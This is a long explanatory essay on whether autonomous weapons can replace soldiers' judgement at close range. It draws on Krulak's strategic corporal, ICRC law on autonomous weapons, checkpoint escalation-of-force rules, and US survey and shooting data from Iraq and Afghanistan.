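# Soldiers' judgement at close range and whether autonomous weapons can replace it

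## What are the "last three feet" of war and the strategic corporal?

Some decisions in war fall to a soldier standing a few steps from another person. A sentry may have to decide whether the driver of a car that keeps rolling towards a checkpoint is a bomber or has not understood the signal to stop, or whether a man coming out of a house with one hand raised and the other out of sight is a threat. Armies leave such decisions to the soldiers on the spot, who are often young and junior, because nobody else is close enough to make them.

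An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Critics fear that if armies give such weapons the decisions that soldiers now make at close range, they will lose a judgement about people that no sensor supplies, and that the resulting mistakes could do far more harm than the loss of the lives directly at stake. Others reply that frightened and exhausted soldiers judge badly, and that a machine, which feels no fear, might do better. The dispute draws on two older ideas, one from a broadcaster's remark about conversation and the other from a Marine general's essay about a corporal. Neither was about robots.

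### Murrow's phrase

Edward R. Murrow became famous in 1940 for his radio reports from London during the German bombing. In 1961 President Kennedy appointed him head of the US Information Agency, which promoted American views abroad through broadcasts, libraries and exchanges. On 4 August 1963 Murrow told ABC television's *Issues and Answers* that moving information or policy five or ten thousand miles was an electronic problem. The real art, he said, was "to move it the last three feet in face to face conversation", a line that the State Department's booklet *Edward R. Murrow* prints beside Mark Betka's account of his life. In the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *More History on a Murrow Obsession*, a former CBS news writer recalls that Murrow was already joking in the late 1950s that the network could get a signal to New York from almost anywhere in the world and then fail to get it down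 the hall to the studio.

Gregory Tomlin, a US Army lieutenant colonel who had written a book on Murrow's years at the agency, applied the phrase to soldiers. In *Military Review*, the Army's professional journal, Tomlin (2018) complained that the Army had cut the information operations officer from its brigade staffs. He argued that soldiers on patrol who stop and talk with residents are best able to carry a message the last three feet. Residents who trust a patrol may report suspicious behaviour to it, or deny its enemies a place to hide.

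Tomlin was writing about talking with residents. He wrote that this engagement is "not the same as lethal targeting" and that commanders should not plan the two on the same cycle, so applying his phrase to the use of force stretches it. In this wider sense, the last three feet are the point where a soldier meets another person and has to work out what that person means to do. The phrase is a borrowed image rather than a term of doctrine, and the real distance may be thirty metres. Murrow's contrast still applies, because technology can carry a weapon across the world without settling what should happen when it gets there.

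### Krulak's corporal

Nineteen years before Tomlin, General Charles Krulak, then commandant of the US Marine Corps, opened *The Strategic Corporal* (Krulak, 1999) with a story about a meeting of this kind. Corporal Hernandez leads a squad of Marines at a roadblock in the capital of an invented African country, where an American force is protecting food deliveries amid famine and clan fighting. He has orders to turn back anyone carrying a weapon. His rules of engagement (the orders that set when soldiers may use force) clearly define as hostile anyone who has an automatic weapon or intentionally threatens Marines. By nine in the morning the usual crowd has gathered, mostly women and children with baskets, but a lookout on a nearby roof notices more young men than on other days.

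Half an hour later, the roadblock lies between two rival warlords who are both on the move. Ground fire appears to bring down a relief agency's helicopter a few blocks away. The lookout can see survivors, and he can see one warlord's men rushing across a bridge, so he asks permission to go to the crew's aid. Then three vehicles full of the other warlord's men, followed by a television crew, push through the crowd until the first truck's bumper rests against the barricade. The men are brandishing automatic weapons and grenade launchers. The squad looks to Hernandez as the crowd throws stones, one of which cuts open a Marine's face, and somebody throws a petrol bomb.

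Krulak interrupts the story there to make his argument, then finishes it at the end. Hernandez does not shoot. He considers what he knows, including that gunfire would probably kill civilians and endanger the relief mission, and what he does not know, including what either warlord intends. He keeps the lookout on the roof and radios the neighbouring multinational force, which has already sent medics to the crash but has not heard about the gunmen. It now reinforces its checkpoints. His lieutenant arrives with a second squad and a respected local man who has mediated before. The gunmen see that the odds have turned against them and withdraw, and the mediator calms the crowd through a bullhorn.

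On a plain reading, the rules would have let Hernandez fire at the men by the barricade, since they were carrying automatic weapons. The decision Krulak presents as right is therefore an exercise of discretion, the freedom to refrain from force that the rules would allow. The story is weak evidence, though, because Krulak wrote the ending, in which the reinforcements arrive in time.

Krulak's real example was Somalia, where an American relief operation had turned into the Battle of Mogadishu. He called such operations the "three-block war", in which Marines might meet every kind of tactical challenge within a few hours and three neighbouring city blocks. The Modern War Institute's *Krulak Revisited*, by the National Guard officer Franklin Annis, lists the blocks as humanitarian aid, peacekeeping and mid-intensity fighting. Krulak expected small units to face all this far from senior officers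 and in front of cameras, so that a single Marine could become the most visible symbol of American foreign policy. That Marine is the strategic corporal, a junior leader whose decision on the spot can affect the outcome of a campaign.

The strategic-corporal problem is that a junior leader, under stress and with no superior present, must decide how to treat people whose intentions are unclear, and that decision can help or ruin the whole operation.

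Krulak's remedy was to develop the corporal. He preferred to "equip the man" rather than "man the equipment". He wanted recruit training to build character, because he thought the hardest problems would often be moral ones, and he wanted professional education to continue throughout a Marine's career. He also wanted officers to stop micromanaging and give sergeants and corporals real authority and "freedom to fail", while holding them strictly accountable for how they used it. Some of this became policy. According to Defense One's *Want to Understand the Future of War?* (2018), the Marine Corps lengthened boot camp by ten days and added the Crucible, a 54-hour test on little food and sleep. Annis adds that recruits march more than forty miles in it on about six hours' sleep, and that Krulak raised the required share of high-school graduates among new recruits from 90 to 95 per cent.

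Outside the Marine Corps, the idea came to mean nearly the opposite. Thomas Feltey, an Army officer, traced the change in his master's thesis, *Debunking the Myth of the Strategic Corporal* (2015). Krulak had wanted commanders to trust the strategic corporal, but according to Annis's summary, Feltey found that by 2010 they saw him as a danger to watch closely. That fear damaged mission command, the doctrine of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. Feltey also examined four events: the My Lai massacre, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the rape and murders by American soldiers in Iraq known as the Black Hearts case, and the Panjwai massacre in Afghanistan. By this account, only Abu Ghraib had a major strategic effect. Annis thinks such incidents were remarkably rare in Iraq, given how many people there had cameras.

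This counts against careless versions of Krulak's thesis, in which any slip by a private may lose the war, but less against the thesis itself. All four events were crimes or deliberate abuse, whereas Hernandez has half a minute to make a decision that a decent soldier, acting in good faith, may get wrong. Krulak also claimed only that outcomes *may* depend on such decisions, and Abu Ghraib alone is enough to show that the conduct of junior soldiers can have that much effect.

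### From activation to attack

Whether a machine could stand at the barricade instead depends on what the machine does and what people have decided beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of armed conflict, describes how an autonomous weapon operates in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement, weight, sound or radio signals in its surroundings. The weapon compares these measurements with a target profile, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target, and attacks when they match. The person who activated it does not know exactly who or what it will hit, or when and where. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the adviser Neil Davison says that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not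 the user.

None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine meets the description, and its whole target profile is pressure on a plate. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, examines a more elaborate case, the Israeli Harpy, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The Harpy is a munition that circles over an area in search of radars, and operators can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It detects radar emissions, compares each one with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. People have decided in advance that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assembled the library, and set how close a match must be, but the weapon selects which radar it will destroy. That selection is a delegated decision, meaning a choice about force that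 people have handed to a machine in advance, within limits they set.

With a remotely operated drone, by contrast, a human operator may keep every decision about targets and force, as the Turkish news channel Anews explained in November 2026. The operator may sit thousands of miles away but still looks at the particular target and chooses to fire. Under the ICRC's definition, steering itself or locking on to a target that a person has already picked does not make a weapon autonomous.

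States have been negotiating their own wording in an expert group in Geneva. Its draft of December 2025, the *Rolling Text* (2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the target's parameters. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 states agreed on a text in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the text was adopted that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose.

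Suppose a gun at Hernandez's roadblock had the target profile "person carrying an automatic rifle". His rules of engagement already come close to this. If the gun were remotely controlled, an operator watching a screen could still notice the women and children behind the truck and wait for the lieutenant. An autonomous gun would have opened fire when the truck arrived, unless its designers had foreseen this scene and programmed it to hold fire. The example is mostly hypothetical for now. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and nearly always with a supervisor who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening.

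### The law at the barricade

Any attack, with or without such a weapon, has to satisfy three basic rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war:

- **Distinction:** attackers must tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and may aim only at combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
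- **Precautions:** they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.

These duties bind people, not weapons. The ICRC concludes that before activating an autonomous weapon, commanders must judge whether every strike it might make would be lawful, and that they cannot delegate this judgement to a machine. Sari disagrees. He argues that a commander can know in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. That has to be checked after activation, when only the machine is there to do it. If no legal assessment could ever pass to a machine, Sari argues, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, which the ICRC does not maintain. He accepts, though, that current systems cannot make the value-laden judgements that proportionality requires. Sari seems to be right on the narrow point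 about radars. At a roadblock, however, his argument helps the critics, because the machine would have to check a human being.

### Three meanings of intent

The machine would often have to check a person's intent, a word with several meanings in this debate. *Commander's intent* is the purpose and desired end of an operation, stated so that subordinates can adapt when the plan fails. For Hernandez it was roughly to keep the food moving and the city calm. *Hostile intent* is the threat of imminent force from the person on the other side of the barricade. Rules of engagement require a soldier to infer it from behaviour, and Hernandez did not know whether the gunmen had it. The *soldier's own intention* is what the soldier is trying to do by acting. For example, two soldiers may fire the same shot, one to protect a friend and the other to avenge him.

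A weapon might do well on one of these and fail on another. A planner can write down a commander's purpose, at least in part, but the weapon has to infer hostile intent from a stranger's conduct in the moment. Legal protection can also depend on what the stranger means to do. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for himself keeps his protection from attack, but if he steals them to help the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part in hostilities. The two thefts may look identical on camera. Surrender raises the same difficulty, since a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to aim it can produce similar sensor readings.

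### The critics' argument

Krulak's essay contains nothing about autonomous weapons, and the ICRC's case rests on law and humanity more than on strategy. Critics who join the two get an argument in four steps:

1. **Small acts at close range can matter strategically.** A shot, or a decision not to shoot, can turn a population or a government at home against a whole operation.
2. **Doing them well takes judgement about people.** Hernandez had to weigh gunmen, a frightened crowd and his own squad, and his rules of engagement did not settle the matter for him.
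3. **Machines lack that judgement.** They match sensor readings to a profile that somebody wrote earlier, and the meaning of a gesture depends on circumstances that the profile may leave out.
4. **So delegation loses it.** An army that hands these decisions to machines gives up the judgement its soldiers would have used, provided that real soldiers, frightened and short of time, do use it.

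## What judgement does a soldier use at close range?

Krulak's corporal faced men who carried their rifles openly. Sentries in Iraq and Afghanistan had to judge drivers who approached a checkpoint without slowing down. Such a driver might be a suicide bomber, or he might be tired, hard of hearing, arguing with a passenger or unable to read the sign in the dusk. The sentry had a few seconds to work out which.

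### What the rules leave to the sentry

American troops abroad act under the Standing Rules of Engagement, which date from June 2005. Much of the document is secret, but *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook for its operational lawyers, sets out the parts that a sentry needs. A senior authority may declare a whole group hostile, and troops may then attack its members on sight unless they are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight (*hors de combat*). Soldiers may attack anyone else only because of what that person is doing. A bomber in an ordinary car wears no uniform, so a sentry usually has only the person's conduct to judge by.

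A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the American authorities have designated. It also includes force that directly obstructs the mission. *Hostile intent* is the threat of imminent force, including threats of force to obstruct the mission. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean "immediate", and a person of any rank may have to judge whether force is imminent from all the facts and circumstances known to the troops at the time.

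A driver who rams the barrier has committed a hostile act, but if he merely keeps coming, any case for shooting him rests on hostile intent, and the definition doesn't list signs by which to recognise it. Gaston (2017) grants that a broad reading lets soldiers respond to critical threats, but warns that it also leads them to see threats where there are none. In Afghanistan, troops killed civilians for getting too close to checkpoints or convoys, for running away when international forces approached, and for tending irrigation ditches and crops. If both coming closer and running away can pass for hostile intent, the judgement depends heavily on what the soldier expects.

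Once a person has shown hostile intent, soldiers may use all necessary means in self-defence. They should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but the rules do not require it. They may use more force than the threat involves, provided its nature, duration and scope do not exceed what is needed to respond decisively. A sentry who reasonably concludes that a driver means to attack may therefore shoot immediately.

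### An old drill with a new purpose

Between the first suspicion and the shot, armies have put a graded series of warnings and lesser measures, which they call escalation of force. It is not an integral part of the standing rules. Its older form came from peacekeeping and crowd control, and soldiers learned it as five words:

1. **Shout** a warning.
2. **Show** the weapon and the readiness to use it.
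3. **Shove**, or otherwise hold the person back without a weapon.
4. **Shoot** a warning shot.
5. **Shoot** to stop the threat.

The drill covered how much force to use against somebody soldiers had already identified as a threat, such as a man throwing rocks. In Iraq, they more often did not know whether there was a threat. After many civilians died at checkpoints and near convoys in the spring and summer of 2005, the command there adopted the same measures to find out what an approaching stranger meant to do. By May 2007, soldiers in Iraq carried a card instructing them to use escalation of force, if time allowed, to determine whether hostile intent existed.

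That left soldiers with a circular instruction. Trainers were still teaching them to begin the steps only after recognising hostile intent, but according to the card, they were to use the steps to recognise it. Some training material tried to avoid this problem by referring to "perceived" hostile intent, but sentries then had to decide on the spot what "perceived" meant. A more sensible proposal was to let soldiers begin as soon as anyone came close enough to make them even slightly uneasy, since a shout or a spotlight hurts nobody, and to stop treating the measures as a fixed sequence.

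### The car, from first sight to inquiry

*Noticing* starts before the car arrives. The squad has set out signs in the local language, cones, lights and barriers that force a driver to slow and turn. According to *Rules of Engagement*, a checkpoint's layout can give clues to a driver's intent, because it gives each driver something to respond to. The sentry notices this car because most cars brake at the first sign and this one does not.

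She then has to infer intent from very little evidence. In Iraq the number of people in the car was a useful cue, because almost all suicide car bombers travelled alone, and children on the back seat made an attack unlikely. Hands mattered because most attacks begin with them, and any manoeuvre that seemed meant to gain a tactical advantage mattered too. Soldiers also reported sweating, shifty eyes and general nervousness as cues. None of these is conclusive, since plenty of harmless people drive alone, and many of them will sweat when a foreigner points a rifle at the windscreen.

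So she signals by shouting, waving a flag, using a loudspeaker, or shining a light or laser at the windscreen. The signal warns an innocent driver and gives her better evidence, because she can watch what he does next. She learns a good deal if he ignores an order he has understood, but almost nothing if he never saw it or mistook it for something else, so she has to judge how the checkpoint looks from behind the wheel. If he keeps coming, she raises her weapon so that he can see it. She cannot shove a moving car, so barriers and tyre strips replace that step.

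A car keeps approaching while a sentry signals to it. At 50 kilometres an hour it covers a hundred metres in about seven seconds, so a second warning that takes three seconds lets a possible bomber get some forty metres closer. This is the *wait at personal risk*, and unlike the earlier steps, it requires nerve more than perception. The sentry improves her chance of being right about the driver by accepting a larger chance that she and her squad will die if he is a bomber. A good checkpoint layout makes the wait less dangerous by slowing the car and keeping it further away. Convoys and foot patrols seldom have this protection, because they cannot arrange the ground in advance.

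Then she decides whether to fire a warning shot, fire to disable the car, or fire at the driver. If the threat becomes obvious at any point, she may skip the rest of the sequence. The Army's lawyers acknowledge that she cannot consult the card in her pocket, and say that a soldier in a crisis must rely on principles absorbed in training. They therefore recommend practice with role players, for instance at a mock roadblock where a group of paramilitaries walks up peacefully, grows agitated and may open fire.

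Last, she has to *answer for the result*. The usual test is whether a reasonable soldier in similar circumstances would have believed that the driver was a threat. It allows for honest mistakes, so she may kill a harmless man and still have acted lawfully. In March 2007 the coalition command in Iraq assured its troops that their superiors would stand by them over split-second decisions, but such assurances did not remove the risk of prosecution. Laguna, a lawyer who had served as a Marine infantryman from 2004 to 2008, cited several high-profile criminal investigations as evidence that the hostile-intent standard is difficult to apply in the field. The sentry may be the one who walks over to the car after the shooting, and investigators can ask her what she saw and why she fired.

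Real encounters are less orderly than this. A shout can get the driver's attention, give him an order and prompt the reaction that settles the question, all within a second. How often soldiers get it wrong is separate from what the task demands of them.

### Najaf, April 2003

The best-known American example of a confrontation calmed in this way comes from the invasion of Iraq. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Hughes was leading soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division into Najaf, a city holy to Shia Muslims, to meet a senior cleric. The cleric had agreed to see the Americans but wanted them to protect his home first, according to a report in Dawn, which drew on CNN's footage. His house was on the same street as the Ali Mosque, and a crowd that thought the soldiers were heading for the mosque blocked the road, shouting and waving them back. CBS News' *A Calm Colonel's Strategic Victory* reports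 that agitators had spread a story that the Americans had come to seize the mosque and arrest the cleric.

Hughes ordered his soldiers to smile, go down on one knee and point their weapons at the ground. The mood eased, and he marched his men away. The Toledo Blade's *Army makes adjustments in effort to prevent abuses* (2003) reports that he had 130 soldiers and that they came back the next day to a much calmer town.

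Hughes saw that the crowd was angry because people had misunderstood where his men were going, and that pushing more soldiers forward would reinforce the misunderstanding. He could hardly explain himself over the noise, so he had his men kneel and lower their rifles to show that they were not about to storm the mosque. He also understood how easily he could lose control of the situation. Three years later, he told CBS that a single round fired in the air would have led to "some sort of massacre".

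It is a good story, but people have drawn too much from it. Hughes was not a corporal. In an interview for the United States Institute of Peace's *Iraq Experience Project* (2004), he said he had been commanding a battalion in his twentieth year in the Army, and he mentioned earlier experience in Haiti. The junior soldiers promptly obeyed a strange order while a crowd shouted at them, which takes discipline but is not the judgement that Krulak wanted from a corporal. The city was not uniformly hostile either, as the Los Angeles Times (2003) described between 2,000 and 3,000 people greeting Hughes's convoy with chants and salutes at about the same time. Accounts also differ slightly on the basic facts. Dawn reports some 200 protesters on 2 April, while CBS reports hundreds on 3 April.

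Nobody can know what would have happened if Hughes had stayed on his feet and pressed on. He believes that damage to the mosque might have raised every Shia in Iraq against the coalition and drawn in Syria or Iran, but that is his own estimate. The episode also became famous because it ended well in front of television cameras. The Toledo Blade article that praises Hughes mentions that American troops had recently killed eight Iraqi policemen by mistake while the policemen were chasing bandits. Hughes's success shows that a commander can do this, but we can't tell from one case how many would.

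### The girl with the goats

A case from Afghanistan involves a different part of judgement. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes serving in a US Army Ranger sniper team that was watching routes across the Pakistani border in the spring of 2004. The team climbed all night and hid behind a low outcrop of rock, where a farmer spotted them at daybreak. Soon a girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats. She walked a long, slow loop around the soldiers and kept glancing at them. They heard chirping and took it for her whistling to the goats, but later realised that it came from a radio she was using to report their position.

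She left, and Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. The team saw them coming up a draw in the mountainside and won the firefight. But the noise brought out the whole village, and the soldiers called for extraction because they could not have held off a mob.

Scharre argues that the laws of war allowed the soldiers to shoot her, because they set no minimum age for a combatant and a person who scouts for the enemy is taking part in the fighting. He is equally sure that shooting her would have been wrong. When the team discussed the day back at their safe house, including what they might do differently next time, nobody raised the possibility of shooting her.

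That last detail matters more than the legal point. As Scharre remembers it, the soldiers never treated the child as a target, even though he writes that her goat-herding was not a convincing ruse. They did not weigh her life against their own safety. This kind of restraint comes from the values people already hold, and a definition of hostile intent does not include it.

Scharre says a machine programmed to kill lawful enemy combatants would have attacked her. A programmer could forbid attacks on children, which would protect this girl if the sensors judged her age correctly, but that rule would not cover the next case that no programmer had thought of. Scharre's point is that his team needed no instruction to handle the girl's case. He led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which does not ban autonomous weapons. He also allows that machines free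 of anger and fatigue might make war more humane, so he is not a campaigner with a fixed position.

Scharre is describing himself and his friends, many years later, to introduce an argument, so his story has the limits of any memoir. The soldiers were also hardly typical. Roth, who interviewed Scharre for an Army magazine, notes that he had graduated from the Ranger and sniper schools and had finished the Ranger regiment's selection programme with honours. A team that was more frightened, or whose friend had just been killed, might have behaved differently. The team also worked out only afterwards that she had a radio, so what looks like mercy in hindsight may have been partly doubt.

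### Teaching people to read strangers

Colonel Tom Kolditz, who headed the behavioural sciences department at West Point, told the Toledo Blade that savvy behaviour like Hughes's "doesn't just happen by accident" and credited it to education and training. If he is right, armed forces should be able to teach it, and the Americans have tried in at least two ways.

*Expanding Combat Hunter* (Schatz, Reitz and colleagues, 2010) traces the Marine Corps' Combat Hunter course to 2007, when the Corps wanted to fill a gap in training small units for close combat. According to the U.S. Marine Corps, a later version lasted four weeks and had three parts. Marines learned to observe with binoculars, night-vision goggles and thermal sights, to track a person over different kinds of ground, and to profile, which means working out a person's intention in order to decide whether he is a threat.

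Profiling starts from a baseline, the ordinary pattern of a place, and looks for departures from it. Instructors sort the cues into groups:

- posture and gesture
- involuntary signs such as flushing or sweating
- the distances people keep from one another
- the way they use streets and buildings
- symbols such as flags and graffiti
- the general mood of a place

A market that is empty at its busiest hour is a cue, and so is a man whom everyone else in the street is avoiding. Krulak's lookout picked up a similar cue when he noticed more young men than usual in the crowd. Comparing what people do with a local baseline has an advantage over using a list of suspicious acts, because running or sweating means little until a Marine knows how people there normally behave. Learning a baseline takes time, so a unit that has just arrived does not have one.

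The evidence that the course works is encouraging but indirect. A pilot study found that trained Marines supplied more meaningful intelligence, and researchers found that students of Border Hunter, an extended 20-day version held in April 2010, also improved in this respect. Useful reports are a reasonable measure, but a Marine could write excellent ones and still shoot the wrong driver. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, a study by the 1st Marine Expeditionary Force found that good tracking and attention to such signs uncover about 80 per cent of roadside bombs. But Marines can find a bomb by noticing disturbed earth, without judging anyone's behaviour, so this figure is weak evidence that they can read people.

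The U.S. Marine Corps reported that the course's website gave its aim as a "more ethically minded, tactically cunning and lethal Marine". Those qualities can support one another, because a Marine who recognises that a man is harmless has no reason to shoot him. But the course, as its hunting name suggests, trains people to look for targets, and counting the threats they find does not show how many harmless people they also suspected.

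In 2011 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Strategic Social Interaction Modules, which aimed to teach soldiers how to deal with strangers whose language and customs they did not know. Its ideal was the "good stranger", a person who can walk into an unfamiliar place and win cooperation without intimidating anyone. Police officers face a similar task every day, so the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed both police and soldiers. They found that the good strangers among them treated an encounter as a chance to build trust, even when they had an order to enforce.

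It is hard to teach people to build trust. Kyle McLean and colleagues later ran a randomised trial, in two American police departments, of a course that had grown out of the DARPA work. Officers who took the course gave more priority to fair treatment when they answered questions about an imaginary encounter, but the departments' records showed no clear change in how often they used force. Police work differs from war, and officers use force too rarely for a small trial to detect a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a soldier who gives better answers in a classroom will act differently at a barricade.

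### Skill and discretion

Both programmes mostly teach *skill*, the ability to read people correctly. The encounter with the girl on the mountain required *discretion*, as did the one with the gunmen at Hernandez's barricade. Skill and discretion are easy to confuse because, from the outside, both look like an armed soldier not firing.

If the sentry sees that the driver is merely lost and lowers her rifle, she has shown skill but has not used discretion, because a lost driver has no hostile intent and the rules gave her no permission to shoot him. Hughes's success at Najaf was also largely a matter of skill. A crowd that shouts and blocks a road because it fears for its mosque is a doubtful target under any rules, so he gave up that day's meeting with the cleric rather than a clear permission to shoot. If Scharre has the law right, his team did use discretion, because it had permission to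 shoot and chose not to.

A soldier's skill can be checked against the facts. The driver either was a bomber or was not, and an investigator can often find out afterwards, which makes it possible to count errors and compare soldiers with machines. Discretion can't be checked this way, because two people who agree on every fact about the girl could still disagree about whether the soldiers should have accepted the danger she put them in. A sensor that recognised scouts without error would have identified her sooner, but it would not have supplied the discretion to decide whether to accept that danger.

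At the checkpoint, a sentry uses discretion and skill together. If she already has grounds to fire, she can use her discretion to give the driver one more signal, which gives her more time to use her skill. But if he is a bomber, members of her squad could be killed or injured because she waited. US rules give unit commanders an obligation as well as a right to defend their units, so a commander may order her not to wait.

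## How often do soldiers get it wrong?

In Iraq and Afghanistan, US Army researchers asked troops how they treated civilians, and American commanders counted the people their sentries and convoy gunners had shot. The survey covers conduct and attitudes, while the shooting counts come closer to measuring how often troops mistakenly kill drivers who meant no harm.

### What troops in Iraq admitted

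The Army surgeon general's office sent its fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT-IV) to Iraq in 2006. The fieldwork ran from 28 August to 3 October, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and, for the first time in these surveys, asked about battlefield ethics. The main result, according to Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007), was that about one in ten admitted needlessly damaging Iraqi property, or needlessly hitting or kicking a non-combatant.

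In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011), 37 per cent of the soldiers surveyed said they had insulted or cursed civilians to their faces, 13 per cent said they had damaged property without need, and 6 per cent said they had hit or kicked someone. Eleven per cent said that members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to get the mission done. According to the Sun Journal, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

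Published figures disagree on how many soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Warner and colleagues put the share at 44 per cent, whereas Common Dreams (2007) gives 55 per cent for soldiers and 40 per cent for Marines. Even at the highest figure, almost half would not commit to reporting. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official as saying that troops with angry thoughts had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who said they had mistreated people or property.

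Harben reports that troops with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental-health problem were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants. *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), based on the next team's survey of 2,195 soldiers a year later, reports that misconduct rose over roughly the first nine months of a deployment and then fell. Growing exposure to combat accounted for the rise. Soldiers who had been under threat and unable to respond because of the rules of engagement were also more likely to insult civilians, so rules that protect civilians may also make soldiers resent them.

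These answers are good evidence that war makes some soldiers cruel, but they reveal little about how well soldiers judge strangers, because a soldier who kicks a prisoner has not mistaken him for a bomber. They are also self-reports from the worst years of the war, and some soldiers who had mistreated people presumably didn't admit it, even on an anonymous form.

Training seemed to help. In one brigade of about 3,500, officers and sergeants led their own soldiers in 60-to-90-minute discussions of film clips, including the village scene in *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share reporting needless damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent. But the study had no untrained group for comparison,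 and the second survey came ten months or more into the deployment, when misconduct tends to fall anyway, so the training may not account for all of the improvement.

### Shootings at checkpoints and near convoys

*Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2011) is based on a manual review of secret American logs of the Iraq war. The review found 13,963 incidents at checkpoints or involving convoys from 2004 to 2009. Most ended harmlessly, but the dead included 681 civilians, at least 30 of them children, and 120 insurgents. Channel 4 (2010) also reports 2,218 wounded civilians.

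The command in Iraq made its own count of incidents over eight weeks in early 2006, including those in which nobody fired. Stars and Stripes' *US seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006) reports an average of about ten incidents a day, with 5 per cent ending in a civilian's death and 11 per cent in an injury. The logs show a similar figure of about five civilian deaths per hundred incidents, although a single incident could kill several people.

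In Afghanistan the count was more one-sided. *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (Oppel 2010, New York Times) reported that American and NATO troops had killed 30 people and wounded 80 in 95 such shootings since the previous summer. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the troops, told them by video that they had shot "an amazing number of people" and that, to his knowledge, "none has ever proven to be a threat". In a longer version of his remarks, printed in Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal*, he added that he was not criticising the soldiers, who had to decide very quickly in unclear situations.

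Two of the Iraqi cases show how such a death could come about. In September 2008 an elderly man with cataracts drove a pickup towards an American convoy. The soldiers shouted, waved, showed their weapons and fired warning shots. He eventually tried to stop, but his brakes were bad, and they killed him. In Ramadi in June 2005, a car carrying eleven people kept coming at more than 40 miles an hour despite hand signals. A Marine fired at the front grille from about 100 metres, as the drill allowed, and the bullets apparently passed through the car near the floor, where the family had put its children. Seven people died. The troops wrote these accounts themselves, so some scepticism is in order, but they describe following the procedure without panic or rage and still failing to prevent the deaths.

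### Why nearly all the victims were harmless

The counts start only when a soldier feels threatened, so they cannot support reading McChrystal's remark to mean that his soldiers were nearly always wrong. Nobody logged the thousands of cars whose drivers braked at the first sign and whom the sentries rightly let through. The counts also omit cases in which a sentry held fire and the car blew up.

Bombers are also rare, so most alarms will be false even when a sentry's judgement is excellent. Suppose 10,000 cars approach a checkpoint and one carries a bomb. The sentry shoots the bomber, but she also shoots one in every thousand harmless drivers. She has judged 99.9 per cent of the drivers correctly, yet ten of the eleven people she shot were innocent. Bombers would be just as rare for a machine. To do better than this sentry, it would have to mistake fewer than one in a thousand harmless drivers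 for a bomber, without missing the real one.

Some approaching cars did carry bombs. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, the second most senior American general in Iraq, told Stars and Stripes that a gunner near Fallujah had opened fire the week before on a car that turned out to be full of explosives. A sentry who never fired would never shoot an innocent driver, but would also let bombers through.

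Many of the checkpoint deaths were avoidable. Chiarelli wanted gunners to count the heads in a car, tested lasers to get drivers' attention, and had videos made to explain that an erratic driver might be a mother distracted by her children. The Carnegie Council's *The Real "Surge" of 2007* (2008) credits changes to the rules in 2006 with cutting checkpoint killings from about one a day to one a week. The war logs suggest a smaller drop, from almost six civilian deaths a week in 2005 (nearly 300 in total) to fewer than two a week between May 2006 and the end of 2009 (320 in total). The improvement was not steady. The figure in Democracy Now!'s headline *429 Iraqis Killed, Wounded at U.S. Checkpoints in Past Year* (2007) covers the twelve months after Chiarelli's changes began. The war itself also changed over those years, but it looks as though soldiers of the same age, with the same reasons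 to be afraid, killed far fewer people once they had better equipment and procedures.

Commanders were sure that these deaths had wider effects. Chiarelli thought they helped explain how the insurgency kept replacing its losses. In Afghanistan, according to Oppel, the senior enlisted man in the NATO force said that many detainees at Bagram had joined the insurgents after troops shot people they knew. This evidence is only testimony, but neither man had a motive to exaggerate the harm his own side had done, and it supports the critics' claim that small acts at close range can have strategic effects.

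### What goes wrong before the shot

Larry Lewis led the work on autonomy and artificial intelligence at CNA, an American research organisation that has long analysed military operations. He told a UN meeting that humans are fallible and gave two failed missions as examples, according to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship*. CNA (2018) drew on recent battlefield experience to challenge a belief widely held by delegates at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, that the remedy for the weapons' risks was human control over the final decision to fire. According to CNA's summary, Lewis called this approach "too narrow" and proposed judging weapons by outcomes, with safeguards for civilians at every stage.

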